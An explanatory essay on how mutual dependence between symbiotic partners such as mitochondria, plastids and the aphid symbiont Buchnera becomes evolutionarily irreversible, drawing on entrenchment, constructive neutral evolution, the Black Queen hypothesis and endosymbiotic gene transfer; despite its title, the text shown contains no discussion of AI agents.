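# How dependence between partners becomes irreversible: organelles, insect symbionts and the comparison with AI agents

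## Three partnerships that became permanent

Symbiosis is a lasting interaction between organisms of different species. It includes parasitism, which harms the host, and mutualism, in which each species does better than it would alone. In some symbioses one partner, the endosymbiont, lives inside the cells or body of the other, its host. Many of these arrangements are temporary, but in a few the partners have lived together for so long, and changed so much, that neither can now survive or reproduce without the other.

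Three cases are central to the study of how this happens. Mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in the cells of animals, plants and fungi, descend from a bacterium. So do plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. The third case is *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and makes nutrients missing from the aphids' food.

Biologists call a partner obligate if the other cannot survive or reproduce without it, and facultative if it can. These three cases are unusual because each partner is obligate for the other. Büyüktaş, Lorberg and de Vries (2025) point out in *Evolution of molecular communication in the permanent Azolla symbiosis* that most symbionts that hosts pass to their young need the host, but hosts rarely depend on the symbiont for survival.

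### Genes, selection and chance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein, and an organism's genome is all of its DNA. Biologists measure a genome's length in base pairs, the paired chemical units that make up DNA. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled microbes known together as prokaryotes, have no separate compartment for their genomes. Eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and the mostly single-celled organisms called protists) keep nearly all their genes in a nucleus, which a membrane separates from the rest of the cell. The few genes outside it, in mitochondria and plastids, became an important clue to where those structures came from.

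A mutation is a change in the DNA, often a copying error. Whether it spreads depends partly on fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves compared with others in its population. In natural selection, variants that raise fitness become more common and variants that lower it disappear. Selection also keeps existing genes working. Mutations break genes all the time, and a gene stays intact over long periods only because organisms with broken copies leave fewer descendants. If an organism can get by without the gene, the broken copies persist. Moran (2007), in *Symbiosis as an Adaptive Process and Source of Phenotypic Complexity*, gives the example of tryptophan, an amino acid that all organisms use to build proteins. The distant ancestors of animals could make it, but animals get it from food and have lost the ability entirely.

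Gene frequencies also change by chance, which is called genetic drift. Drift is strongest in small populations because chance matters more in small samples. Ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about one time in six, but ten thousand tosses almost never give seven thousand or more. In a small population, a slightly harmful mutation can spread to every member just because its carriers happened to have more young.

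Symbioses also differ in how each new generation of hosts gets its symbionts. Parents can pass them to their offspring (vertical transmission), or hosts can pick them up from the environment or from unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission). *Intimate partnerships* (Carey, 2015) describes a horizontal case, the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Minutes after hatching, each squid sucks in a little seawater with a cell or two of the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, which then settles in the animal. Mitochondria, plastids and *Buchnera* are all transmitted vertically, so the same host and symbiont lineages stay together and each evolves in the presence of the other.

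### The mitochondrion

The mitochondrion began as an alphaproteobacterium, a member of a large and varied group of bacteria that still has many free-living species. Its host was an archaeon. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) place that host among the Asgard archaea, the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes.

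Each partner's original contribution is less certain than its present one. Today the mitochondrion makes ATP, the molecule that cells spend as fuel, and the host provides nutrients and almost all the mitochondrion's proteins. *Nitrogen fixation in eukaryotes* treats ATP as the main force behind the partnership from the start. Kay and colleagues find their timeline compatible with a different exchange, syntrophy, in which microbes live on one another's metabolic products, and they note that the oceans stayed largely without oxygen for more than a billion years afterwards. The bacterium or the host may also have gained nothing from the early arrangement. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cautions that their present need for each other does not show that the relationship began as a mutualism.

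The merger is hard to date because no fossil records it and it doesn't correspond to any branching point on the tree of life. Kay and colleagues dated two events that the merger must fall between. They used a relaxed molecular clock, which converts differences between gene sequences into time, lets the rate of change vary between lineages, and uses fossils to fix some of the dates. They estimated that the mitochondrial line split from other alphaproteobacteria between 2.37 and 2.13 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

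They narrowed the range of dates by dating gene duplications, in which a genome acquires a second copy of a gene. Duplications are much more frequent in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes, so a series of them among genes of alphaproteobacterial origin suggests that the bacterium was already living inside its host. The earliest ones cluster around 2.2 billion years ago. Two of them produced parts of the machinery that brings proteins into the mitochondrion, which is hard to explain unless a host was already sending proteins there.

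Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, disputes the timeline. He argues that an oxygen-adapted bacterium inside a host that had not evolved with oxygen would have exposed the host's genes to damaging by-products and so sped up their mutation. A short burst of rapid change could then look like a long stretch of slow change in a molecular clock analysis. This objection applies mostly to another of Kay and colleagues' conclusions, that the host had a nucleus and an elaborate internal skeleton before the bacterium arrived, and less to the age of the bacterial duplications. The dates were already uncertain. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity were synchronous* cites molecular estimates for the origin of eukaryotes from 2.10 to 0.91 billion years ago, and puts the oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils at 1.62 billion. "About two billion years ago" is a fair summary, with an uncertainty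 of several hundred million years.

Mitochondria and chloroplasts (the green plastids of plants) hold fewer than 5% of the genes found in their free-living bacterial relatives, according to Kelly (2021) in *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,000 different proteins, yet their own genome has fewer than 100 genes. According to *MitoCOGs*, even the most gene-rich mitochondrial genome known, that of the protist *Andalucia godoyi*, encodes only 66 proteins of known function and six predicted proteins of unknown function. Many of the other ancestral genes were lost permanently, and some moved to the host's nucleus.

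### The plastid

The host in the second merger was already a eukaryote. Plastids descend from a cyanobacterium, a bacterium that photosynthesises and releases oxygen as plants do. Pietluch, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores*, identify the ancestor as a species similar to *Gloeomargarita lithophora*, a freshwater cyanobacterium alive today. The host was an unidentified protist that lived by consuming other organisms. It took in the cyanobacterium and from then on had a supply of sugars made with sunlight. It is much harder to say what the cyanobacterium gained, though today's plastids depend on the cell around them for most of their proteins.

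Pietluch and colleagues compared 30 proteins from 108 cyanobacteria and plastid-bearing organisms and built 18 dated trees by combining each of six clock models with each of three sets of fossil dates. They conclude that the first surviving lineage of algae split from the rest between 2.1 and 1.8 billion years ago, and that the partnership began before then. The choice of clock model changed the ages more than the choice of fossils did, and published dates for the main groups sometimes differ by over a billion years.

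Fossils can set a minimum age for plastids. *Evolving Perspective on the Origin and Diversification of Cellular Life* gives two competing ranges for their origin, 2.1 to 1.6 billion years ago and 1.8 to 1.1 billion years ago. The red alga *Bangiomorpha*, which must have lived after plastids originated, is about 1.2 billion years old. *A molecular timescale for eukaryote evolution* describes older filaments from central India, interpreted as red algae, that date to about 1.6 billion years ago. If that interpretation is right, plastids are at least that old, and the part of the second range after 1.6 billion years ago is too young.

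The plastid genome shrank about as much as the mitochondrial one. By Kelly's figures, plant chloroplasts also contain more than 1,000 proteins but have fewer than 100 genes of their own. In a separate event, an ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* captured a different cyanobacterium, which became a photosynthetic body called the chromatophore. Pietluch and colleagues date that capture to before 292 to 266 million years ago, while *Evolving Perspective on the Origin and Diversification of Cellular Life* dates it to 90 to 140 million years ago. On either estimate, the chromatophore is far younger than the plastid, so biologists can study an earlier stage of the process in *Paulinella*.

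### *Buchnera* and the aphid

Aphids eat only phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar through a plant. The sap is rich in carbohydrates but very poor in essential amino acids, which animals cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes them for the aphid and receives carbohydrates and non-essential amino acids in return. *Host-specific co-evolution likely driven by diet in Buchnera aphidicola* (Burger, Nicolis and Botha, 2024) describes how the aphid controls the bacterium's output by adjusting what it supplies. This is the clearest of the three exchanges because researchers can still measure what each partner provides.

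*Buchnera* bacteria live in specialised aphid cells called bacteriocytes and pass only from mother to offspring. Burger and colleagues describe how the mother's bacteriocytes release *Buchnera* into her body fluid, and how a nearby embryo takes the bacteria in at a very early stage, then packages them into its own bacteriocytes. Attempts to grow *Buchnera* outside an aphid have failed. Aphids that have lost their *Buchnera* survive poorly and produce few young.

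The partnership between aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera* is much younger than the other two. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, date it to 150 million years ago and count almost 5,000 aphid species that still have it. Burger and colleagues give roughly 180 million years, *Aphids evolved novel secreted proteins for symbiosis with bacterial endosymbiont* gives about 200 million, and *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid* gives a range of 80 to 150 million.

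*Buchnera*'s closest well-studied free-living relative is *Escherichia coli*, the common gut bacterium, so their genomes can be compared exactly. Burger and colleagues list a *Buchnera* strain from the pea aphid at 642,122 base pairs with 579 protein-coding genes, and an *E. coli* strain at 4,641,652 base pairs with 4,315. The symbiont has about 14% of the *E. coli* strain's genome length and 13% of its protein-coding genes. Some *Buchnera* strains have lost more. In *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts*, Liang, Dikow and colleagues (2024) found lengths from 412,404 to 645,850 base pairs across 72 *Buchnera* genomes.

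Liang and colleagues counted 684 different genes across all the *Buchnera* genomes, and *E. coli* has every one of them. Only 256 occur in all the strains. So *Buchnera* looks like a free-living bacterium that has lost most of its genes, with little sign of new ones for life inside an insect. Bennett and Moran report that the first strain sequenced had still kept the genes for making the essential amino acids that aphids need.

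Biologists call mitochondria and plastids organelles, meaning working parts of a cell, but they call *Buchnera* an endosymbiont. The usual test for an organelle, which *Endosymbiosis* takes from earlier work, is whether it imports proteins from its host for at least some functions besides nutrition. Mitochondria and plastids do so on a large scale. *Buchnera* mostly does not, but the distinction is not sharp, since researchers have found at least one protein made by the aphid inside *Buchnera* cells, though they don't yet know what it does there.

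### From origins to permanence

For most of the twentieth century, biologists argued about where organelles came from and had little reason to ask why they stayed. Early in the century, the Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowsky proposed that chloroplasts descended from free-living cyanobacteria, but few took notice. In the interview *The Philosophical Approach*, the molecular biologist Ford Doolittle recalls that the dominant view decades later was still that bacteria had evolved into cyanobacteria, cyanobacteria into more complicated algae, and those algae into all other eukaryotes. On that account, the chloroplast developed within a single line of descent, without a merger.

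Lynn Margulis, an American biologist then publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived the alternative in 1967. In "On the Origin of Mitosing Cells" she argued that mitochondria and plastids descended from different free-living bacteria. The discovery of DNA inside the chloroplasts of a green alga had encouraged her, since a captured bacterium would have brought its own genes. Several journals rejected the manuscript before the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* accepted it, as *Symbiosis is woman* recounts. She also proposed that the eukaryotic flagellum, the whip-like tail some cells use to swim, came from bacteria, but biologists have not accepted this.

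Serious doubts lasted until the mid-1970s, when researchers began comparing the sequences of some chloroplast genes and of ribosomal RNA, which is part of the protein-making machinery in every cell. If Margulis was right, the chloroplast sequences should resemble those of cyanobacteria, and they did. Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, complains that biologists then forgot the earlier objections and stopped rigorously testing the idea of a single engulfment. He objects that this account is too simple, which doesn't challenge the bacterial ancestry of the chloroplast's own genes.

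Biologists largely agreed on the ancestry of organelles by the 1980s, and permanence then became a subject in its own right. In October 2014 the US National Academy of Sciences held a three-day Arthur M. Sackler Colloquium in Irvine, California, titled "Symbioses Becoming Permanent: The Origins and Evolutionary Trajectories of Organelles". Keeling, McCutcheon and Doolittle introduced the resulting papers in *Symbiosis becoming permanent* (2015), where they conceded that some readers might expect the speakers to have little new to say. In their paper from the meeting, Bennett and Moran discussed insect bacteria alongside organelles and described inherited, obligate symbiosis as an evolutionary "rabbit hole" that lineages enter and generally do not leave.

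Mutual benefit is at best an incomplete explanation for why the partners stay together. Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, observes that cells quite often keep an organelle after it has lost the pathway that first made it useful. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, add that even in old endosymbioses each species evolves in ways that often harm the other, and that the symbiont can end up trapped. The ancestors of all these partners, hosts included, once lived independently, so their later inability to separate needs explaining.

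## What it means for dependence to be irreversible

A partnership can benefit its members, one member can depend on the other, both can depend on each other, and the dependence can be irreversible. None of these properties guarantees the next, and irreversibility is the hardest to establish. The four are easy to treat as one property because all of them seem to be true of mitochondria.

### Benefit and dependence

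Suppose a host species has a fitness of 1.0 when it lives alone. It takes in a symbiont and its fitness rises to 1.2, so the benefit of joining is 0.2. At this stage, a host that lost the symbiont would fall back to 1.0. Its dependence, meaning the fitness it would now lose without the partner, is also 0.2.

Many generations later, the host still has a fitness of 1.2 with the symbiont. But it has lost abilities that the symbiont made unnecessary, so its fitness without the symbiont would now be only 0.3. Leaving would therefore lower the lineage's fitness by 0.9, although joining raised it by only 0.2.

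Now suppose the symbiont becomes more of a burden and the host's fitness with it drops to 0.9. The host does worse than its ancestors did alone, but it is still three times as fit with the symbiont as without it, so selection keeps removing hosts that lose the symbiont.

| Stage | Fitness with partner | Fitness without partner | Benefit of having joined | Dependence now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after joining | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
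| After long association | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Same host, costlier partner | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

These numbers are invented, and they assume an unchanging environment so that the ancestor's 1.0 and the descendant's 1.2 are on the same scale. Biologists can rarely compare a host with its ancestor this way. They can remove a symbiont from a living host and measure how much the host depends on it, as they have done with aphids, but the host's free-living ancestor no longer exists. The host's present need for the symbiont therefore can't show that the partnership originally benefited it.

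An organism can also benefit from a partner without coming to depend on it. Legumes such as peas and beans house rhizobia, soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. West, Fisher and colleagues (*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, 2015) class this as a partnership without mutual dependence because the plants can grow and reproduce without the bacteria.

### Dependence on both sides

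The table applies separately to each partner, and the results can be very different, since most inherited symbionts need hosts that could live without them. West and colleagues set two conditions for an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which separately reproducing units merge into one unit on which selection acts as a whole. The first is mutual dependence, meaning that units that could once reproduce independently can now do so only as part of the larger unit. The second is that conflict inside the larger unit is negligible.

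West and colleagues give "contingent irreversibility" as another name for mutual dependence, but they also say that evolution can reverse mutual dependence, citing lineages that have lost their plastids. It is clearer to distinguish the two. Mutual dependence concerns what would happen to today's partners if they separated, while irreversibility concerns whether their descendants could evolve to live apart. In the example, the host's fitness of 0.3 without its partner measures how well it would do alone now, and irreversibility depends on how hard it would be for evolution to raise that fitness again.

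### Contingent irreversibility

The term "contingent irreversibility" is associated with John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* examined how independent units such as genes and cells repeatedly joined into larger ones. Mark Pagel's review of the book, *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995), explains the idea using mitochondria. Something that has reproduced as part of a larger whole for long enough may lose the ability to reproduce alone, so mitochondria released from their cells today would die. The irreversibility is contingent because it results from what happened to the lineage after the merger, and the original exchange didn't require it.

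Contingent irreversibility can explain why partners stay together but not why they joined, because selection can't favour a merger for an effect that appears millions of generations later. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry looked for immediate benefits to explain each merger, and used contingent irreversibility to help explain why it lasted.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, uses a hypothetical case from the early history of life to describe how dependence could become irreversible. Two lineages of cells build proteins from partly different amino acids. Only the first can use set A, and only the second can use set B. They come to live in the same cell, and at first neither needs the other's set. Then amino acids from both sets begin to appear in all the proteins, including the enzymes that handle amino acids during protein-making. The enzymes for set A now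 contain amino acids from set B, and vice versa, so neither system can copy itself alone. Szathmáry concludes that there is "practically no way back".

### How later changes entrench earlier ones

In Szathmáry's case, the merger becomes hard to undo because later changes rely on it. Biologists call this entrenchment and have studied it most closely within single proteins, where the effect of a mutation often depends on which other mutations are already there. Suppose mutation 1 is harmless and spreads by chance, and then mutation 2, which is harmless only in proteins that already have mutation 1, spreads too. Reversing mutation 1 would have done no harm before mutation 2 spread, but now it would damage the protein, even though neither mutation improved it.

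In *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection*, Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin (2014) used a computer simulation to measure how common this is. They started with a bacterial protein of 238 amino acids and gave the highest fitness to versions as stable as the original. Mutations arose at random, and each one's chance of spreading through a population of 10,000 depended on its effect on fitness. They ran the simulation 100 times, each time until 50 mutations had spread.

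They then undid individual mutations at different points in each run. They measured entrenchment as the fitness lost by undoing a mutation later minus the fitness lost by undoing it just after it spread, with fitness on a logarithmic scale. The same subtraction works for the imaginary host, using plain differences in fitness. Undoing the partnership lowered the host's fitness by 0.2 at the start and 0.9 later, so later changes entrenched the partnership by 0.7.

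In about 81% of the pairs that Shah and colleagues examined, the later mutations had made the earlier one more harmful to undo. For 60% of mutations, the harm tended to keep growing as more changes accumulated, a tendency they call modest. The average increase was only about 0.18% of fitness, but by the formula in their model, a mutation that reduces fitness by that much is more than three million times less likely to spread through the population than one with no effect on fitness.

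But changes don't always entrench earlier ones. When Shah and colleagues simulated proteins adapting to a new optimum, beneficial mutations became easier to undo over time. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* reports a similar contrast in vertebrate and insect genomes, with strong entrenchment at sites where selection resists change and the opposite trend at sites where it favours change. *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* compares a protein from two strains of the virus. Switching an amino acid to the other strain's version was harmful on average, but at a substantial number of sites it did no harm.

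The simulations are also disputed. Schmelkin, Carnevale and colleagues (2025), in *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis*, argue that a widely used type of model lets proteins drift away from their original fitness, so the changes it produces aren't neutral. When they required fitness to stay constant, they found a "surprising lack of entrenchment" over realistic periods. The group's journal article, *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution* (Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues, 2026), repeats that conclusion in its title. Their criticism applies less clearly to Shah and colleagues, who used a different kind of model in which average fitness fell by only about 0.05%. It is still unclear how common entrenchment is when the changes are truly neutral.

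Proteins are also only an analogy for partnerships. The same reasoning applies to symbiosis, but the percentages for proteins do not. In a symbiosis, the early change is the merger itself, and the later changes are mutations in the host or symbiont that are tolerable only while the other is present.

### Dependence that nobody gains from

In 1999 Arlin Stoltzfus proposed that complexity can build up through steps that bring no advantage, an idea now called constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) lists many features of cells that may have arisen this way.

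*Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* describes how one molecule can come to depend on another. Molecule B happens to stick to molecule A without affecting what A does. Some mutations that would have disabled A on its own are now harmless, because B keeps A working. One of these mutations spreads by genetic drift, and from then on A cannot work without B. The system now has an extra essential part but works no better than before. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* calls the result an "accidental dependency".

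A return to independence is possible, but less likely than further dependence. As *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* explains, the only way back is to reverse the particular mutation that caused the dependence, whereas many other mutations could create new dependencies. If eleven neutral mutations are equally likely to spread, and ten would deepen the dependence while one would undo it, the next to spread has a ten in eleven chance of deepening it. Each new dependency adds another mutation that the lineage must reverse to become independent again.

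Deacon (2022), in *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution*, applies similar reasoning to whole organisms. When two organisms live together and share abilities, selection no longer keeps both versions of each ability intact. Each organism loses a different ability, and eventually each needs the other. Deacon adds that this happens only if the overlap lasts reliably for a long time. If hosts were often without the symbiont, selection would keep removing those that couldn't manage alone.

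The imaginary host could have become dependent in this way. Its fitness with the symbiont stayed at 1.2 throughout, while its fitness without the symbiont fell from 1.0 to 0.3. If no host was ever without a symbiont, selection could not have acted against that fall. A biologist who measured the fitness of hosts with their symbionts in every generation would have seen no change.

It is hard to show that a particular dependence arose neutrally, because losing a gene can also save resources, and the finished system may look the same either way. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues discuss ways to tell neutral and adaptive histories apart.

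### The Black Queen hypothesis

*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) is about gene loss that saves resources. It is named after the queen of spades, which players try to avoid in the card game Hearts. Morris and colleagues argue that some biological functions are like that card. They take resources to perform, but some organism has to perform them, and the benefits leak out to neighbours. An organism that stops performing such a function saves those resources and lives off what leaks from the others.

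Their main example is *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny cyanobacterium that is among the most abundant organisms in the ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile seawater enough builds up within hours to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus*. Most of its close relatives have a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene. It survives because other microbes break down peroxide inside their own cells. Peroxide passes easily through cell membranes, so this also lowers the concentration in the water around them.

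Morris and colleagues give a rule for when such a loss will spread. The benefit *B* is the fraction of a scarce resource that the mutant saves. The enzyme contains a lot of iron, and they estimate that a cell without it needs about 0.2% less, so *B* is 0.002 where iron is scarce. The cost *C* depends on how much protection the neighbours supply. For a mutant that can't survive alone, and in the simple case where growth rises in proportion to protection,

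*C* = (protection needed − protection received) / protection needed

where the protection needed is the amount that allows the fastest growth. The loss spreads if *B* is greater than *C*. With *B* at 0.002, the mutant has to receive more than 99.8% of the protection it needs. A very small saving can make an organism dependent, but only if the service it relies on is almost complete. If that condition holds, the loss spreads quickly by evolutionary standards. Morris and colleagues calculate that one mutant could give rise to 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years.

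*Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* describes the helpers as passive rather than cooperative, since they perform the function for themselves and their neighbours benefit by accident. As helpers become rarer, *C* rises until further losses bring no advantage, which limits how far the process can go. The dependence runs one way if only one function is leaky, but *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* points out that with two or more, different lineages can lose different functions and come to need each other.

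This two-way version may bear on the origin of mitochondria. Some accounts propose that the ancestor of mitochondria and its host first traded metabolic products in a microbial mat. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* suggests that, if they did, this kind of gene loss could have begun to make them dependent on each other before one lived inside the other.

*The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* reports that Black Queen dynamics have evolved in the laboratory. The conditions can be hard to meet, though. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* followed single *E. coli* cells that had lost the ability to make an amino acid. Their normal neighbours leaked so little of it that the mutants grew poorly, and clusters of mutants used up the little there was. The mutants had an advantage only when the researchers added amino acids or when leakage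 passed a threshold.

*Prochlorococcus* also differs from an aphid or a mitochondrion because it depends on a service that several unrelated species can provide. The original hypothesis was that bacteria that feed on organic matter protect it, but *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that competing photosynthetic microbes do too. It may also be able to regain the lost gene, since bacteria often pass that gene between species and *Prochlorococcus* seems to acquire foreign genes as readily as many other bacteria. Morris and colleagues infer that regaining the gene would bring no net benefit. A lack of benefit can keep a lineage dependent for a very long time, even if becoming independent again would be fairly easy.

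### The arithmetic of return

How easily a lineage could return to living alone depends on whether it can recover its lost abilities one at a time. Suppose a host has lost three functions that it needs to live alone, and each function has a one-in-a-million chance of coming back at any given birth.

If the three functions are useless unless all are present, and hosts with only one or two of them don't persist, then all three have to return in the same birth. The probability of that is one in a million cubed, or 1 in 10^18, so the expected wait is 10^18 births. In a population with a million births a week, that is about 19 billion years, longer than the age of the universe.

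If the host's descendants can keep each function as it returns, the three functions can return one at a time. The first can be any of the three, which takes about 333,000 births on average (1,000,000/3). The second can be either of the remaining two, which takes another 500,000, and the last takes another 1,000,000. The total is about 1.8 million births, more than 500 billion times fewer than if all three had to return in the same birth.

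Whether partial gains survive matters much more than how many functions were lost. With ten lost functions instead of three, the number of births needed rises to 10^60 if all the functions must return at once, but only to about 2.9 million if they can return one at a time.

Both calculations assume that the functions return independently and that their chances of returning stay constant. The second also assumes that a regained function is never lost again. It counts only births in the line that already has the earlier gains, so it leaves out the time each gain takes to spread. Real lineages will often fall between the two figures. For example, a useless but harmless gain may, by luck, last long enough for the next one to arrive.

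Many losses also have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being reversed. One reverse mutation can repair a gene with a single damaging mutation, but a deleted gene has to come from another organism or evolve again. Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, in *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, note that bacteria passed strictly from parent to offspring have little access to other bacteria's genes, which could restore what they have lost. Their genomes also tend to keep degrading, so they have more and more functions to recover.

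A host lineage can regain a function that would help it live alone and then lose it again, because selection acts on hosts in the conditions they actually meet. Suppose each of the three functions would raise the imaginary host's fitness without its symbiont by about 0.23, taking it from 0.3 back to 1.0 in three steps. If every host has a symbiont, the first step brings no advantage, and mutation will eventually break the gene again. If maintaining the function lowers fitness at all, selection will remove it sooner. But if 1% of hosts are born without a symbiont, the first step raises average fitness by 0.0023 (1% of 0.23), and selection will favour it as long as it lowers the fitness of the other 99% by less than about that much.

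Irreversibility is a matter of degree and depends mainly on whether a lineage can preserve a partial recovery. Regular periods without the partner make that possible. Reliable transmission from parent to offspring eliminates those periods and, for bacteria, also cuts off the supply of replacement genes. Sachs and colleagues rightly qualify their claim when they call this kind of transmission "often an irreversible evolutionary endpoint".

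## How genes moved from organelles to the host nucleus

Many of the genes that a mitochondrion or plastid would need to live alone are now in the nucleus of the host cell, so an organelle that left the cell would leave them behind. Biologists use the term endosymbiotic gene transfer for the movement of genes from an endosymbiont or organelle into the host's nuclear genome. Each transfer takes several steps, and most of the DNA that begins the process never becomes a working gene in the nucleus.

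### From stray DNA to a working gene

First, DNA has to get out of the organelle. Organelles can break open when a cell is under stress, when they fuse or divide, or when the cell digests its worn-out parts. *Intercompartmental Piecewise Gene Transfer* (Szafranski, 2017) lists these routes and another, in which sperm mitochondria break down inside the egg and release their DNA.

The DNA then has to join a chromosome. Chromosomes occasionally break across both strands, and enzymes repair the break by rejoining the ends. If a stray piece of organelle DNA is nearby, the enzymes can insert it into the gap, whatever genes it contains. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* (Maier, Zauner and colleagues, 2013) cites a complete mitochondrial genome of 367,000 base pairs in the nucleus of *Arabidopsis*, a small research plant, and a complete chloroplast genome of 131,000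 base pairs in the nucleus of rice.

A gene that arrives this way usually does nothing, because its promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA, suits the bacterial type of machinery inside the organelle. It may gain a new promoter by landing next to or inside an existing nuclear gene. In some lineages, the genetic code is another obstacle. In invertebrate mitochondria, the DNA triplet TGA stands for the amino acid tryptophan, but in the nucleus it means "stop", so a transferred gene that contains it would produce a protein cut short.

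If the gene does become active, the cell makes its protein outside the organelle and must then import it. Most such proteins carry a transit peptide, a stretch of amino acids at the front end that marks them for delivery to the organelle. Helper proteins take the marked protein to a channel in the organelle's outer membrane, and a second channel takes it through the inner one. Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues (2024), in *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, explain that the bacterial ancestors of organelles had no ready-made machinery for this import. Bacteria have machinery for exporting proteins, but it can't simply run in reverse. The import channels of mitochondria and plastids combine parts of bacterial and eukaryotic origin, and some parts have changed so much that their ancestry is unclear. The first transfers must have been much harder than later ones,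 because once the channels existed, a newly moved gene needed only a suitable transit peptide for its protein to get in.

For a time, the cell has working copies of the gene in both the organelle and the nucleus. *A Census of Nuclear Cyanobacterial Recruits in the Plant Kingdom* (Makai, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes the last stage, in which the organelle loses its copy or the copy decays into a remnant that no longer works. The organelle depends on the nucleus for that protein only after this happens.

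Some genes have moved only partly to the nucleus. The gene *rpl2* encodes a protein in the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell. Szafranski describes how part of this gene moved to the nucleus in an ancestor of a large group of flowering plants, while the rest stayed in the mitochondrion. In legumes and lettuce, the remaining part has since moved too. In maize, the whole gene has moved.

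### How often DNA reaches the nucleus

Thorsness and Fox directly measured the early steps of this transfer in yeast. Their yeast could not make uracil, a component of RNA, because the nuclear gene *URA3* was defective. They put a working copy of *URA3* on a small circle of DNA inside the mitochondria, where it didn't restore uracil production. A cell could grow without added uracil only if the circle left the mitochondria and reached the nucleus. This happened in about one in 50,000 cells per generation (2 × 10^-5).

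As *Molecular Poltergeists* points out, this test counted DNA that reached the nucleus whether or not it joined a chromosome, and it missed any fragment that lacked the complete gene. In a similar test reported in *Yeast EndoG prevents genome instability by degrading cytoplasmic DNA*, the DNA stayed in the nucleus as loose circles that cells easily lost. Yeast has an enzyme, Nuc1, that destroys stray mitochondrial DNA. In ageing cultures, long pieces of DNA reached the nucleus 4 to 22 times as often in cells without Nuc1, so the enzyme seems to stop 75% to 95% of these transfers.

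In 2003, two groups ran experiments on tobacco that could detect chloroplast DNA that had entered the nuclear chromosomes. Both put a gene for antibiotic resistance into the chloroplast genome, with a promoter that works in the nucleus, so a plant would become resistant only if the gene moved there. Huang and colleagues used pollen from these plants to fertilize ordinary ones. Tobacco normally inherits its chloroplasts through the egg, so a resistant seedling had to have received the gene from the pollen's nucleus. Stegemann and colleagues instead looked for resistance among the cells of the plant body. *Nuclear Integrants of Organellar DNA Contribute to Genome Structure and Evolution* reports about one transfer in 16,000 pollen grains and one in five million body cells.

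The pollen rate is about 300 times higher, possibly because chloroplasts break down and release their DNA as pollen develops. Both experiments undercount the DNA that moves, since they detect only pieces that include the resistance gene. They also overstate how often a working gene results, because the researchers had already supplied the promoter. The new genes don't always last. *Instability of Plastid DNA in the Nuclear Genome* (Sheppard and Timmis, 2009) examined nine tobacco lines that had acquired the resistance gene in their nuclei. Five were losing the gene through deletion, four of them apparently while individual plants were growing.

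Mitochondrial DNA still moves into the nuclear genome in people. In *Nuclear-embedded mitochondrial DNA sequences in 66,083 human genomes*, Wei, Schon and colleagues (2022) examined the genomes of the mother, father and child in 8,201 families. In two of these families they found three pieces of mitochondrial DNA in the child's nuclear genome that neither parent had. They calculate a rate of 2.44 × 10^-4 per generation, or about one birth in 4,100, although they also give a rounder figure of one in 10,000. Because the calculation rests on only two families, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 34,000 to one in 1,100. An older estimate quoted in *The genomic landscape of polymorphic human nuclear mitochondrial insertions* was about five per million germ cells, which would be nearer one birth in 100,000.

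Most of this DNA could never become a useful gene. Half of the different insertions that Wei and colleagues found across the whole population were no longer than 156 base pairs, which is too short for almost any complete gene. Longer insertions tended to be rarer, as they would be if selection were removing them. Szafranski notes that biologists have found fairly recent transfers of working genes in plants and protists but not in animals or fungi. So the later steps, rather than the supply of DNA, limit gene transfer in animals.

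### Why the traffic runs one way

Most cells have many mitochondria, and most plant cells have many chloroplasts. A cell can survive when one of them bursts and spills its DNA, but it will probably die if its nucleus bursts. Maier and colleagues therefore describe gene transfer as going one way, from broken organelles to the host.

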